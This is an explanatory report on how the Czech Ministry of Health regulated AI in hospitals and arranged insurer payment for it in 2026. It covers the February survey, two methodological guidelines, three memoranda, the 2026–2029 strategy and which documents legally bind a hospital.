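# Czech rules for artificial intelligence in healthcare and its payment by health insurers

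## What the ministry announced in February 2026 and how Czech healthcare is run

Czech hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) mainly to read medical images, shorten scans and cut paperwork. They began using it before the state had written common rules. Public health insurance, which pays for nearly all Czech care, covers only one service that relies on AI. In February 2026 the Czech Ministry of Health (Ministerstvo zdravotnictví) said that it would draft rules for the use of AI in hospitals and that it wanted public health insurers to pay for technologies that use AI.

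The ministry made the announcement while presenting a national survey, in which about two thirds of 105 respondents reported using or testing AI in clinical practice. The ministry's slides, *Národní průzkum využívání umělé inteligence ve zdravotnictví*, list five people: the health minister, Adam Vojtěch; Lukáš Lambert, head of imaging at Motol University Hospital in Prague; David Zogala, head of nuclear medicine at Prague's General University Hospital (VFN); Petra Krulová of the Czech nurses' association; and Adam Gřunděl of the ministry. Two of the five run departments that make or read images, and nearly every clinical example on the slides comes from imaging.

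Vojtěch, who studied law and media, became health minister for the third time in December 2025. In *Waiting Room Full of Data*, an interview in the year's first issue of the business magazine POSITIV Business & Style, he said the state's role was "to establish transparent rules, security standards, and an ethical framework" for digital tools. He also said the ministry was setting up expert groups to follow new technologies and recommend how to introduce them safely.

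The ministry soon put the part of its promise about hospitals in writing. On 21 February 2026 it received a freedom-of-information request about its AI policies. In its answer, *Odpověď Ministerstva zdravotnictví na žádost o informaci dle zákona č. 106/1999 Sb* (2026), it wrote that it was preparing a methodological guideline on building AI into the infrastructure of healthcare facilities. A methodological guideline is guidance, published in the ministry's bulletin, on how hospitals and practices should proceed. The ministry also planned to work with doctors on clinical guidelines, which are expert recommendations on how to diagnose or treat a condition, and to present a strategy for the whole sector at the end of the year.

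What the ministry announced about payment is less clear. Neither the survey slides nor the ministry's answer mentions payment by insurers, but the requesters had not asked about it, so the omission proves little. In January, Ministerstvo zdravotnictví's *Seznam poradců ministra zdravotnictví* (2026), a list of the minister's advisers, already assigned the payment of digital services, among other things, to Tomáš Doležal, and the preparation of AI guidelines and the coordination of talks with insurers, hospitals and manufacturers to Ondřej Volný. A deadline appears only in an undated news teaser beside Tribune.cz's *Opozice popohání ministra, ať s reformou neotálí*, according to which medical devices with AI are to have the chance of insurance payment within a year of reaching the market. The teaser names no speaker, so it may record the February promise or a different one.

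### Who runs the system

The ministry drafts health legislation, issues decrees and guidelines for the whole sector and directly runs some of the largest hospitals. Most providers (in Czech law, any hospital, clinic or practice that delivers health services) are outside its direct control. In *Activities on artificial intelligence in the Czech healthcare*, a set of slides from November 2021, the ministry official Zdeněk Gütter counted 188 hospitals and about 30,000 providers. Gütter (2021) also said that providers shared health data electronically only in part because of fragmented ownership, differing standards and a lack of economic incentives. Fragmented ownership matters for AI too, because the ministry can instruct a hospital that it runs, but a hospital that belongs to a region, a town or a private company will change its practice only in response to law, persuasive guidance or money.

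The ministry's Health Technologies Section, created at the start of 2026 and headed by Markéta Foldyna Hellová, is responsible for AI. Gřunděl leads the section's department for innovation, strategic development and digital technologies. The ministry also has a committee for AI in healthcare. None of these bodies approves AI tools for the whole country. The ministry answered that there is no single central approval procedure for all AI systems in healthcare, and that checks happen in several layers, many of them at the hospital that wants the tool.

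One of those layers is SÚKL, the State Institute for Drug Control, which supervises medical devices as well as medicines. Its role covers AI software that is a medical device or that somebody wants to test in a clinical investigation. In an investigation, SÚKL assesses the software's safety and an ethics committee reviews the ethics. A national register of medical devices records AI products by device class. An officially authorised independent organisation, called a notified body, certifies all but the lowest-risk devices for sale, and it may be in another EU country. SÚKL does not certify devices itself.

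ÚZIS, the Institute of Health Information and Statistics, manages national health data and runs the National Health Information System. In Root.cz's *Od hlasových asistentů k datovým standardům*, Petr Kajzar, a general practitioner who also advises on data standards, singles out the system as an enormous advantage for the country. ÚZIS has no say over whether a hospital may use a given tool, but it matters here because finding out whether a tool improved patients' health, and not just the reading of their scans, requires records of what happened to those patients afterwards.

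Doctors also organise by specialty in medical societies, whose umbrella body is the Czech Medical Association of J. E. Purkyně (ČLS JEP). One of its member societies, ČSAIM, deals with AI in medicine, and Zogala is its vice-chair for education. On 18 February 2026 the ministry and ČLS JEP signed a partnership memorandum that, according to ČLS JEP (2026), sets a regular framework for cooperation on the quality of care in general. The ministry's own officials can explain how to connect an AI tool to a hospital's network, but the ministry needs the societies because only specialists can credibly recommend when a radiologist should rely on one.

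Health insurance is compulsory, and Gütter likened the contribution to a tax. Employees and their employers pay most of it, and the state pays for children, pensioners and some other groups. The contributions go to public insurance funds, seven in Gütter's count, of which VZP is by far the largest. These insurers sign contracts with providers and pay them for care. How much they pay depends largely on the payment decree, which the ministry issues every year. According to Ministerstvo zdravotnictví's *Přehled změn zdravotnické legislativy od ledna 2026* (2025), the 2026 decree sets the amounts and their limits, and supports care even if that means a planned deficit. Each year's decree leads to hard bargaining and lawsuits, as Ryšavá (2026) noted of the 2027 decree in *Nová mapa operací i méně endoprotéz*.

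Volný told POSITIV Business & Style (2026) that insurers pay for only one AI-based service, screening for diabetic retinopathy, in which a device photographs the back of a diabetic patient's eye and AI assesses the picture. A hospital must generally pay for any other AI tool from its ordinary income or a grant, and the ministry has no grant programme of its own devoted solely to AI in healthcare. This gives hospitals a financial reason to favour tools that increase their income. Software that halves the length of a scan may pay for itself if the hospital can fit in more patients and the insurer pays for them, while software that catches a tumour a doctor would have missed may bring the hospital nothing extra, even though it may be worth far more to the patient. Hospitals can use the rules to judge which tools to trust, but they also need a way to pay for them, so the two halves of the February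 announcement depend on each other.

### Four kinds of tool

"AI in healthcare" covers products that have little in common beyond the name, and the law treats them very differently.

The most familiar kind reads medical images. A Czech example is Carebot's AI MMG, which assesses mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. The tool is meant to serve as an additional independent assessor alongside doctors, according to Týden.cz's *Smlouvy zdržují AI ve zdravotnictví. Její přínos pro mamografii je přitom klíčový* (2026). It points out suspicious findings and can also support a doctor's judgement that nothing is wrong. Other software of this kind looks for lung nodules or estimates the age of a child's bones, and both uses appear in the ministry's February slides.

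A second kind changes how the scanner makes the image. A magnetic resonance (MRI) scanner builds a picture from many successive measurements while the patient lies still. Taking fewer measurements saves time but leaves a noisier or less complete image, which a neural network then cleans up or fills in. In computed tomography (CT), a weaker X-ray beam lowers the radiation dose but gives a grainier picture, which software repairs in a similar way. The ministry's slides show two examination times falling, from 4:02 to 2:19 and from 4:35 to 1:35. If these are minutes and seconds, the cuts are about 43 and 65 per cent. The slides give no number of patients, so these figures are illustrations rather than trial results. The ministry still puts this use first when it explains AI to the public. A post that Zdrávko ČR (2026) shared on 27 November opens with shorter MRI examinations and lower radiation,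 and refers to the experience of specialists at Motol and VFN.

More clerical tools transcribe the conversation between doctor and patient and draft a medical report, which the doctor then corrects and files. Czech doctors also use the English term for this, ambient scribing. Kajzar estimates that every hour of direct care brings one to two hours of documentation and administration, and reports that Czech doctors already save time with such assistants. But Kajzar cautions that if the assistant puts one long paragraph into an outpatient record system that is twenty or thirty years old, the doctor has to sort the medical history, medicines and working diagnosis into the proper fields by hand.

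Finally, general chatbots are not built specifically for medicine. In Ministerstvo zdravotnictví's *AI na MZd inspirace pro veřejnou správu*, ministry staff describe Microsoft Copilot as an everyday assistant for writing, meeting minutes, e-mails and work with data. They first tried it with ten licences. Patients use chatbots too, and some now bring a printed answer to the doctor. SÚKL's patient guide, *Umělá inteligence ve zdravotnictví* (2026), which the ministry prepared with ČSAIM and the Czech Association for Artificial Intelligence, says chatbots are suitable for explaining medical terms, summarising long reports, translating, and drawing up questions before a visit. It warns patients never to enter their name, birth number or address.

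Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), software counts as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment, regardless of how capable or accurate it is. Image-reading software therefore usually qualifies, while a general chatbot usually does not. A company that sells a program for finding signs of cancer in mammograms has declared a medical purpose and must meet the regulation's conditions before selling it. The maker of a general chatbot offers help with text of all sorts and declares no such purpose. If a radiologist uploads the same mammogram to the chatbot and gets the same correct answer, the chatbot is still not a medical device, and no manufacturer has shown that it is safe for that job. In *Umělá inteligence v českém zdravotnictví*, Gřunděl (2025) told Czech health professionals in June 2025, under a heading about a bad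 habit that had spread, that ChatGPT is not a medical device and that doctors cannot treat such models as a diagnostic aid.

There are exceptions in both cases. If a company built a chatbot on the same underlying model and sold it to tell patients which symptoms need a doctor, the chatbot would fall under the MDR. A program that only stores and displays images may fall outside the regulation. Software that shortens scans tends to be covered because it is part of the scanner or processes the images doctors use for diagnosis, and a network that removes noise could also remove a small lesion.

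Note-writing tools are the most borderline case. A tool that only transcribes and tidies up a conversation has no diagnostic purpose, but it probably gains one if its maker adds a function that suggests the diagnosis. The AI Act, a second EU law, draws a similar boundary around the systems it classes as high-risk, which face its heaviest duties. Chambers' legal commentary *Artificial intelligence is changing healthcare* places automated processing of medical records outside the high-risk class as a rule, but notes that a chatbot advising patients on top of those records would bring duties of its own. Because a software update can add a new purpose, a hospital cannot permanently settle a product's classification when it buys it.

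### The course of 2026

- Start of the year: the ministry creates the Health Technologies Section.
- February: the ministry presents its survey, promises rules for AI in hospitals and says that it wants insurers to pay for AI-based technologies.
- 8 July: universities, medical societies, patient organisations, the institute that trains doctors after their degree, and public bodies join in a memorandum on safe AI in healthcare, which the University of Ostrava's *A joint step towards safe AI in healthcare* describes.
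- 24 November: the ministry presents its first strategy for AI in healthcare, for 2026–2029, and opens an information website for patients and health workers. As Domácí Politika's *Nemocnice dostanou jednotná pravidla pro AI i pro její úhrady* (2026) reported, the concrete tasks are to come in yearly action plans, the first of them within six months of the strategy's approval.

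## How widely Czech hospitals use AI and how many have rules for it

Most Czech hospitals and other providers that answer surveys about AI already use or test it, and most have no formal rules for it. In the survey the ministry presented in February 2026, 67.6 per cent of respondents used or tested AI in clinical practice. Brejlová reported in *Stát dohání pravidla na používání AI ve zdravotnictví* in November that 39 per cent of institutions in the same survey had no internal rules for using AI and nearly 30 per cent had only informal ones. The ministry's slides give little detail on who answered, so it is unclear how far these figures hold for Czech healthcare as a whole.

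### The February 2026 survey

The Czech Ministry of Health asked 105 respondents 30 questions in its largest survey on the subject so far. The slides give the respondents' provider types and regions, but the published results are percentages for the whole group, with one exception for radiology, so they can't show whether large teaching hospitals differ from small clinics.

Of the respondents, 67.6 per cent used or tested AI, 45.7 per cent saw a significant benefit from it in clinical practice, 84.7 per cent would welcome a single strategy for the health sector, and 41.9 per cent were interested in joining pilot projects. If all 105 answered each question, 71 used or tested AI and 48 saw a significant benefit, so at least 23 of the 71 did not report one. Some may have only just begun. The ministry's question combined testing with routine use, so a hospital that had borrowed a demonstration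 version for a month counted the same as one that ran AI on every chest X-ray. The benefit figure reflects respondents' own impressions, given on a five-point scale of agreement, and does not measure patients' health.

According to the slides, 82.9 per cent use or test AI in radiology, which is more than the share who use or test it at all. That would be 87 of the 105 respondents, but only 71 use or test AI, so the percentage must be based on a smaller group, whose size the ministry does not state. Of the group sizes below 105, only 35, 41, 70, 76 and 82 can give 82.9 per cent after rounding.

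The ministry may have meant that 82.9 per cent of respondents who work in radiology use or test AI. AI would then be more common in radiology than elsewhere, but how much more depends heavily on the missing number of radiology respondents. With 35 of them, 60 per cent of all other respondents would be using or testing AI; with 82, only 13 per cent would. Or the ministry may have meant that 82.9 per cent of AI users use it in radiology. No whole number out of 71 gives that percentage, but 58 out of 70 does, so this reading works if one user skipped the question. Radiology would then dominate the use of AI, but the share of radiology departments that have any would remain unknown. The figure therefore doesn't establish that four in five radiology departments use AI.

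A bigger unknown is how many providers the ministry approached. Under a heading for that number, the slides give only the 105 completed questionnaires, so readers can't calculate a response rate from them. This matters because people who use AI have more to report and are probably more interested in responding. If users were twice as likely to answer as non-users, a sample with 67.6 per cent users would come from a population with about 51 per cent. If they were three times as likely, the true share would be about 41 per cent. When the ministry asked what training respondents would prefer, "no interest in any" made up only 2.9 per cent of the answers. This is weak evidence that the respondents were keen on AI, because sceptics may want training too.

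The 105 respondents are also few compared with the roughly 30,000 providers that Gütter counted in 2021, and they may not have made their decisions independently. Josef Bělica, governor of the Moravian-Silesian Region, told the regional broadcaster Polar that all the region's own facilities use AI, with licences costing about 2.5 million crowns a year. If each of those hospitals had returned a questionnaire, a single regional policy would have appeared as several adopters.

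The survey is good evidence that AI has spread well beyond a few enthusiasts, but it does not show that two thirds of Czech hospitals use AI, let alone two thirds of healthcare providers.

### Why the earlier surveys do not show a trend

The Czech Association for Artificial Intelligence had already put the share of hospitals using AI at 64 per cent. Brejlová dates that figure to January 2025, but it had appeared by 1 November 2024 in CzechTrade's *Two-Thirds of Czech Hospitals Utilise Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a notice from the state's export agency about a conference that the association ran. The survey covered 70 per cent of the country's hospitals. If 64 per cent is the share among those that took part, the share among all Czech hospitals was between 45 per cent, if none of the others used AI, and 75 per cent, if all of them did.

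The hospitals' representatives were less sure that AI was useful. About 45 per cent said it supported their clinical practice, 15 per cent found it misleading or of no benefit, and the rest were undecided. The obstacles they named included late digitalisation, outdated systems, legal and ethical concerns, mistrust and inaccurate results. The similar figure of 45.7 per cent from February 2026 does not show that opinion has stayed the same, because the two groups answered different questions.

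In July 2025 the ministry's own eHealth centre, NCEZ, published the results of a smaller survey in *Umělá inteligence je už běžnou součástí českých nemocnic* (2025). It approached 41 hospitals, and the 33 that took part answered 14 questions. All 33 said they were actively using AI. This survey does report how many hospitals were approached, so even if none of the eight that did not take part used AI, 80 per cent of the 41 did. But 41 hospitals are fewer than a quarter of the 188 in Gütter's count, and NCEZ's announcement does not explain how it chose them.

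| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Association for Artificial Intelligence, by November 2024 (CzechTrade) | 70% of hospitals | Some form of AI in diagnostics or data processing | 64% |
| NCEZ, July 2025 | 33 of 41 hospitals approached | Active use of AI | 100% |
| Ministerstvo zdravotnictví, February 2026 | 105 respondents; number approached not given | Using or testing AI in clinical practice | 67.6% |

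AI use may well have grown since 2024, but these surveys cannot show by how much, because the ministry changed both the group of hospitals it asked and the definition of use. The apparent rise from 64 per cent to every hospital in the country, followed by a fall of a third in seven months, almost certainly did not happen. In July 2025 Gřunděl said that the next round should include more hospitals across the country. A hospital that used AI only to draft paperwork would probably have counted as a user in 2024 and 2025, but perhaps not in 2026, when the question was about clinical practice. A hospital in the middle of a trial clearly counted in 2026 and may not have counted before.

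Poland is closer than Czechia to having a proper series of surveys. In August 2026 its eHealth centre, CeZ, published *IX Edycja Badania stopnia informatyzacji podmiotów wykonujących działalność leczniczą* (2026), the ninth edition of a survey on how far healthcare providers have digitised, which has a chapter on AI. Measuring a trend requires repeating a survey with the same questions and the same mix of providers.

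### What hospitals use AI for

NCEZ has published the most detailed breakdown, with radiology at 22.9 per cent, administration at 15.3 per cent, and oncology, neurology and diabetes care at about 6 per cent each. These cannot be shares of the 33 hospitals, because 22.9 per cent of 33 is not a whole number. They are presumably shares of all the uses that the hospitals named, which would make AI in radiology look rarer than it is. If each hospital had named four fields, for example, radiology would account for about 30 of the 132 mentions, and nearly every hospital in the group could be using AI there.

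The same caution applies to the figures for image types. X-rays accounted for 20.6 per cent, CT for 17.5 per cent and MRI for 11.3 per cent. The most common answer on how the software is delivered was a cloud service, at 25.3 per cent, ahead of direct integration into the imaging system, at 21.7 per cent. A cloud service runs on computers outside the hospital, so a hospital that uses one has to decide what patient data may leave the building and on what terms.

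The ministry's slides show the time a hospital hopes to save with AI, with an examination, presumably an MRI, cut from 4:02 to 2:19 minutes. These figures probably refer to a single scan, because an MRI examination normally consists of several scans in a row and lasts much longer than four minutes. An examination with five scans of 4:02 each, plus ten minutes for getting the patient in and out, would last about 30 minutes without AI. It would last about 21 and a half minutes with AI if the software shortened every scan equally. Each scan would be 43 per cent shorter but the whole appointment only 28 per cent shorter, which is still enough to fit more patients into a day.

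Another ministry slide concerns children's bone age, which doctors estimate from an X-ray of the hand when a child grows unusually fast or slowly. It shows a margin of error of plus or minus eight months beside one of plus or minus four, implying that AI halves the error. The slide doesn't include how many children this is based on or what the estimates were compared with. The ministry also lists a smaller dose of contrast agent, the substance that makes tissues stand out on a scan, among the benefits of AI.

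For mammography, there is an estimate that separates use from testing. In July 2026 Jan Daneš, who chairs the ministry's commission for breast cancer screening, said that about 30 per cent of Czech mammography sites already used AI and that many others were testing various systems, Týden.cz reported. The estimate covers tools from all makers, although Daneš gave it at a product launch by one of them, Carebot. He is in a good position to know, but the figure is rounded and no published count supports it.

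The share of the country's mammograms that AI reads could also differ from the roughly 30 per cent of sites that use it, because sites vary in size and some do not run the software on every image. Volný told POSITIV Business & Style that some facilities offer women an AI assessment of their mammogram for an additional fee. The share of mammograms could therefore be well below 30 per cent, or above it if the busiest sites bought the software first. A Carebot representative put the number of screening mammograms at over a million a year, so each percentage point is more than 10,000 examinations. Válková reports in *Do screeningu začne víc promlouvat umělá inteligence* that the ministry now promises that within two years AI will read every image from breast and lung cancer screening alongside the doctors. For breast screening, the roughly 70 per cent of sites that did not yet use AI in July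 would have to start using it.

### Use without written rules

The figures on internal rules have the same weakness as the rest of the February survey. Brejlová also gives them as shares of institutions without separating those that use AI from those that don't. A clinic without AI has little reason to write rules for it, so the 39 per cent that have no rules could be mostly non-users.

Even so, more than half of the 71 respondents using or testing AI must have had only informal rules or none. If the percentages refer to all 105 respondents, about 41 had no rules and about 31 had informal ones, which leaves at most 33 with formal rules. Even if all 33 were users or testers, at least 38 of the 71 had no formal rules. If the percentages refer only to the 71 users and testers, about 49 had no formal rules.

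Medical device law and data protection law apply to hospitals even if they have no internal rules for AI. In its answer to the freedom-of-information request, Ministerstvo zdravotnictví listed what healthcare providers check in practice before they introduce an AI tool: how hard it is to install, cybersecurity, the protection of personal data, and legal aspects. It added that the formal assessment of risks to personal data is primarily the job of the system's operator, typically the healthcare provider. Internal rules set out who in the hospital does this work, who can reject a tool, and who checks it again after the software changes. Without such rules, the work falls to whoever is available, often the IT department, which is well placed to judge cybersecurity but badly placed to judge whether a program misses tumours. When NCEZ asked who decides on the use of AI, IT departments accounted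 for 49.1 per cent of the answers.

Surveys of institutions also miss AI use that the managers filling them in don't know about, such as a doctor pasting a patient's report into ChatGPT, which Gřunděl warned against in 2025. Patients also use AI on their own. According to a survey that Zdrávko ČR shared in October 2026, nearly a third of Czech adults have done so in connection with their mental health. A hospital that has bought no AI may therefore still need a page of rules for its staff.

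The ministry therefore has to regulate a technology that hospitals already use. Vojtěch said in November that AI was already helping in Czech hospitals but that the sector had no common procedure for verifying and introducing it, Domácí Politika reported. A guideline that covers only new purchases would miss the tools hospitals are running now. Many hospitals would first have to find out what AI they have, including functions that came with a scanner or an update, and then check it. Hospitals with informal practices could start by writing them down and filling the gaps. Those without any need something closer to a finished template, especially if they are too small to employ a lawyer or a data specialist.

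The ministry also needs a better starting figure. It plans to review the strategy by 2028 and again in 2030, and the natural measure of success would be the share of AI-using providers that have written rules. The February survey shows only that this share was below half among those who answered. To show an improvement by 2028, the ministry would have to ask the question again soon, publish how many providers it approached, and report AI users and non-users separately.

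## What has been written since February and what force it has

Hospitals that had no written rules for AI in February 2026 could already use two methodological guidelines on AI that the health ministry had published in its bulletin in 2025. The guidelines came out before the ministry promised rules and before Vojtěch became minister. During 2026 the ministry added a patient guide, three memoranda with partners and, in November, the strategy. None of these documents binds a hospital as a law would. Any duty a hospital has regarding AI comes from an EU regulation, a Czech act or a decree.

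### Two guidelines and a missing third

The first guideline came out on 25 June 2025 in Ministerstvo zdravotnictví's *Věstník MZD ČR, částka 9/2025* (2025). Vojtěch's predecessor, Vlastimil Válek, had approved it twelve days earlier. Its 13 pages cover administrative AI, such as speech transcription, shift planning, chatbots and programs that write or edit text. Staff should use only tools that their employer has approved, and should enter no personal data into a tool that the hospital's data protection officer has not cleared. They should not use administrative AI to evaluate employees. The guideline also lists practices that the AI Act bans, with examples from healthcare, such as using AI to persuade patients that they need a medically unjustified procedure.

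The second guideline, on clinical practice, appeared on 19 November 2025 in Ministerstvo zdravotnictví's *Věstník MZD ČR, částka 20/2025* (2025). The 24-page guideline covers software that reads images, supports decisions or drafts medical reports. It applies to every AI system a provider has, bought or built in-house, including those not yet in use. Other chapters cover certification, staff training, patient records and the reporting of incidents.

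Gřunděl presented a plan for three guidelines in June 2025. The third, for IT departments, would explain how to connect AI to a hospital's systems, with the emphasis on cybersecurity. The ministry was still preparing this guideline when it answered the freedom-of-information request in April 2026. In November Brejlová reported that the strategy's concrete measures were not ready either. The delay is a problem for hospitals. Gřunděl said at the July event covered by Týden.cz that a contract for an AI tool can take up to nine months to conclude, mainly because of data protection and cybersecurity.

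The ministry wrote both published guidelines as templates, with blanks for the cybersecurity manager's name and telephone number, and invites providers to adapt the rest. The clinical guideline contains an inconsistency that a hospital would need to resolve before copying it. Its second chapter requires any AI output used as a basis for diagnosis or treatment to go into the patient's record, but its fourth chapter only recommends a note in the record, and only if the AI significantly influenced the diagnosis. This leaves a doctor unsure whether to write anything down, and a cautious hospital would adopt the stricter version. The guideline also uses the name FUTURE-AI for a training programme in the glossary and for an international framework of six principles in the main text, but this inconsistency is harmless.

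### Three memoranda

On 8 July 2026 the ministry, the Czech Association for Artificial Intelligence, ČLS JEP and the Institute for Postgraduate Medical Education (IPVZ) signed a memorandum on AI in healthcare. They agreed to work together on guidelines, pilot projects, checks of the quality and safety of AI tools, and training. The University of Ostrava's list of signatories includes no universities or patient organisations, although Volný, who heads the university's AI department, said the memorandum brought them together too.

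A small group of people worked on these documents. Volný, who advises the minister, chairs ČSAIM, which contributed much of the memorandum. He also led the writing of the strategy's chapter on science and research. This overlap makes the documents more likely to be consistent, but it also means that few of the people involved are new to them.

No insurer signed in July. The insurers joined a separate memorandum with the ministry and ČLS JEP in November. *Konec chaotického zavádění novinek v léčbě?* (Kapuciánová, 2026) described it on 10 November. The memorandum covers new hospital procedures and digital health technologies, but not medicines. ČLS JEP is to assess the clinical benefit and the insurers the cost, while the ministry coordinates and the minister's patient council contributes the patients' view. If there is too little evidence for a technology, the partners may test it in a pilot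 and collect data from practice. Each insurer still decides for itself, so even a favourable joint assessment does not oblige any of them to pay.

The third memorandum is the general partnership that the ministry and ČLS JEP agreed in February. ČLS JEP is the only one of the ministry's partners that takes part in all three memoranda. The Czech Association for Artificial Intelligence helps with guidelines and pilots but has no part in the agreement with insurers, who are themselves outside the agreement on guidelines. If a guideline recommends a tool that the insurers consider poor value, the ministry and ČLS JEP will have to resolve the disagreement.

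### The strategy's eight areas

The strategy's full Czech title is *Resortní strategie pro umělou inteligenci ve zdravotnictví 2026–2029*. "Resortní" means that it covers the ministry's own sector. The government approved the broader National AI Strategy 2030 in 2024, and a separate strategy for electronic healthcare covers 2025–2035. The new strategy has eight areas. Kajzar discusses many of its measures on Root.cz, but not always area by area, so some of the matches below are approximate.

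- Technology: the strategy mentions note-writing assistants for doctors.
- Education and digital literacy: the ministry acknowledges that Czechia has had no national framework setting out what health workers should know about AI.
- Ethics and regulation: the ministry plans guidelines that define a "standard of due care" for doctors who work with AI, including the guarantees they should demand from a supplier.
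- Entry of innovations into healthcare: the plan includes regulatory sandboxes, in which developers can test software on real data under the supervision of the authorities.
- Payment from public insurance: a fast track would give some tools temporary payment while evidence of their benefit accumulates.
- Clinical guidelines: Gřunděl's slides already listed guidelines on AI as missing in June 2025.
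- Science and research: this is the chapter that Volný led. Researchers currently apply to general grant agencies for money.
- Data infrastructure: the ministry can build on the National Health Information System.

The ministry is further along in some areas than in others. In education, it knows what people want. In Ministerstvo zdravotnictví's *Národní průzkum MZd* (2026), the slides from the February survey, practical workshops with specific tools drew 27.8 per cent of the answers about training, and long courses with a certificate drew 7.2 per cent. In ethics and regulation, the ministry can build on the clinical guideline. For clinical guidelines on AI, it depends on the medical societies, whose members write them alongside their hospital work.

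The standard of due care is potentially the most important of the eight for a doctor. The existing guideline calls for doctors to check an AI tool's output critically but does not specify how much checking is enough. Kajzar points out that a doctor who verifies every step by hand saves no time, while one who trusts the tool uncritically may gradually lose the ability to judge. A usable standard would have to specify, for example, whether a radiologist must look again at every image that the software has marked as normal. If the standard only repeats that the doctor has the final word, it will add nothing to the existing guideline.

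### Deadlines and evaluation

Fifty experts from healthcare, the civil service, universities and patient organisations helped prepare the strategy. Action plans will set out the tasks. The ministry has promised the first plan within six months of the strategy's approval, and Domácí Politika reported that the plans will focus on guidelines, payment rules, education and data. Foldyna Hellová said that every measure must have somebody responsible, a date, and a way to evaluate its benefit.

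Domácí Politika and Brejlová give the date of the strategy's presentation, 24 November 2026, but not the date of its approval. If the ministry approved the strategy that same day, the first action plans are due by 24 May 2027, and if it approved the strategy earlier, they are due sooner. The latest possible deadline is about 5 June 2027, because Kajzar called the strategy freshly approved in a commentary that was online by 5 December.

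After that, the ministry will check progress every year and carry out an interim evaluation no later than 2028 and a final one in 2030. The schedule is tight at the start. The ministry presented the strategy for 2026–2029 with about five weeks of 2026 left. If the first action plans appear in late May 2027, hospitals and officials will have at most 19 months to act on them before the interim evaluation. If a hospital started buying a tool in June 2027 and contract talks took nine months, the tool would enter use around March 2028. The interim evaluation could then cover guidelines and contracts, but little about patients' health.

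The next regular parliamentary election is due in autumn 2029, so a new government may well be in office when the ministry publishes the final evaluation. A new minister would have less reason to hide the failures of a strategy someone else commissioned, but also less reason to finish it.

### What binds a hospital

| Document | Who adopts it | Example | Effect on a hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation | EU institutions | MDR, AI Act | Binding directly, without a Czech law |
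| Czech act | Parliament | Act 372/2011 on health services | Binding |
| Decree | A ministry, where an act authorises it | Decree 444/2024 on medical records | Binding within the limits of the act |
| Methodological guideline | The health ministry | The two AI guidelines of 2025 | A recommendation |
| Clinical guideline | Medical experts | Recommendations on Alzheimer's disease | A recommendation on how to treat patients |
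| Memorandum | Its signatories | The AI memorandum of July 2026 | None for a hospital that did not sign |
| Strategy | The ministry or the government | The AI strategy for 2026–2029 | None until somebody turns it into one of the above |

The ministry describes both AI guidelines as recommendations, and no act makes them binding. Gřunděl also called them a guide and not an order on his slides. Publication in the ministry's bulletin does not make a text binding. The June 2025 issue carried the first AI guideline, recommendations on Alzheimer's disease, and a notice about a supplement to the Czech pharmacopoeia, the official book of quality standards for medicines. Everyone concerned has had to follow the supplement since 1 September 2025 because the act on medicines makes it binding.

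Ministerstvo zdravotnictví noted in its explanatory report that the binding 2025 payment decree applies only where a provider and an insurer have not agreed otherwise on payment.

A hospital that ignores an AI guideline therefore faces no penalty for that alone. The disciplinary proceedings mentioned in the first guideline are ones the employer brings against a member of staff under the hospital's internal rules, so a hospital that has never adopted the guideline has nothing to enforce. The ministry can order only the hospitals it runs to follow the guideline.

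A hospital that does not follow the guidelines may break the law, because they mix recommendations with existing legal duties. The clinical guideline requires a certificate for any diagnostic AI in routine use. This duty comes from the MDR and would apply without the guideline. The same is true of the duty to report serious incidents with a medical device. The ministry only recommends that hospitals also keep an internal record of minor errors. For annual training, the law requires instruction in the use of medical devices, but the guideline cites no law for the yearly interval. The legal force of a sentence in the guideline depends on the act or regulation behind it, not on whether the verb is "must" or "should".

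### How a recommendation can still count

A guideline can also matter in court. Under Act 372/2011, providers are responsible for the proper provision of care, and the clinical guideline points out that they remain responsible when they use AI. Care must be *lege artis*, that is, it must follow recognised medical practice. The act cannot describe what this means for every new technology, so in a dispute the judge usually relies on expert witnesses.

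Suppose a program marks a chest X-ray as normal and the doctor signs the report without looking at the image, missing a visible tumour. The clinical guideline advises doctors to compare the program's output with their own assessment. The patient's lawyer could present this advice as the ministry's description of careful work, and an expert witness might agree. But the guideline would not decide the case. A hospital could show that it had a good reason to proceed differently, and one that followed the guideline could still lose if it had overlooked something obvious. Legal writers already cite the guidelines. *Obligations of healthcare providers when using artificial intelligence systems*, an article on how the AI Act relates to *lege artis* care and informed consent, cites the one from June 2025.

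Contracts are a more direct way to make the clinical guideline's recommendations binding. An insurer and a hospital could agree that the insurer will pay for an AI-assisted examination only if the hospital follows the guideline. A hospital could also write the guideline's requirements into its purchase contract with a supplier. For a regional hospital that the ministry cannot instruct, such a clause would probably have more effect than another strategy.

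The strategy has less force than any of this. It commits the ministry politically to writing rules, but it did not change hospitals' legal duties. In a post that Zdrávko ČR shared on 29 November, Vojtěch wrote that the strategy sets clear rules for the safe introduction of verified technologies and the protection of patient data, which is wrong as a description of the law.

### Guidance first

There is a good case for starting with guidance. The ministry can produce it quickly. The clinical guideline went from a draft for internal comment on 30 September 2025 to publication in 50 days, which would be very fast for an act of parliament. Providers can also adapt guidance to their circumstances, and a village practice with one transcription program does not need the same procedure as a teaching hospital with dozens of tools. Some of the questions are also still open, so a decree that settled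 them now might soon need rewriting. In its answer to the freedom-of-information request, Ministerstvo zdravotnictví listed three: who is responsible for decisions that involve AI, how to use algorithms that keep learning in clinical practice, and how to assess the risks of AI systems by a single method.

But voluntary guidance mainly reaches providers that look for it. When the ministry presented its survey in February 2026, the first guideline, which has blanks for filling in telephone numbers, had been available since June 2025, and the clinical one for over two months. More than half of the respondents using or testing AI still had only informal rules or none, though some may have answered before the clinical guideline appeared.

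Kajzar, a general practitioner, writes that he has seen dozens of excellent plans lose their substance in the political process and that he approaches government documents with scepticism, but he finds this strategy surprisingly sober. His worry applies best to the action plans, where the ministry must attach names, dates and presumably money to aims that nobody has had a reason to oppose so far. Insurers, hospitals and software suppliers will find it harder to agree on who pays for connecting AI to a twenty-year-old record system than on whether AI should help doctors.

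Since mid-2025, the ministry has delayed its AI plans more than it has weakened them. Two of the three planned guidelines came out within five months of Gřunděl's presentation, and the work continued after a change of minister. The strategy came out by the end of 2026, as the ministry had said in April, but Gřunděl had listed it among the goals for 2025. The worst delay so far is in the installation guideline, which was part of the same plan as the other two, needed no new law, and was still unfinished ten months later.

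## What European and Czech law requires before an AI tool can be sold

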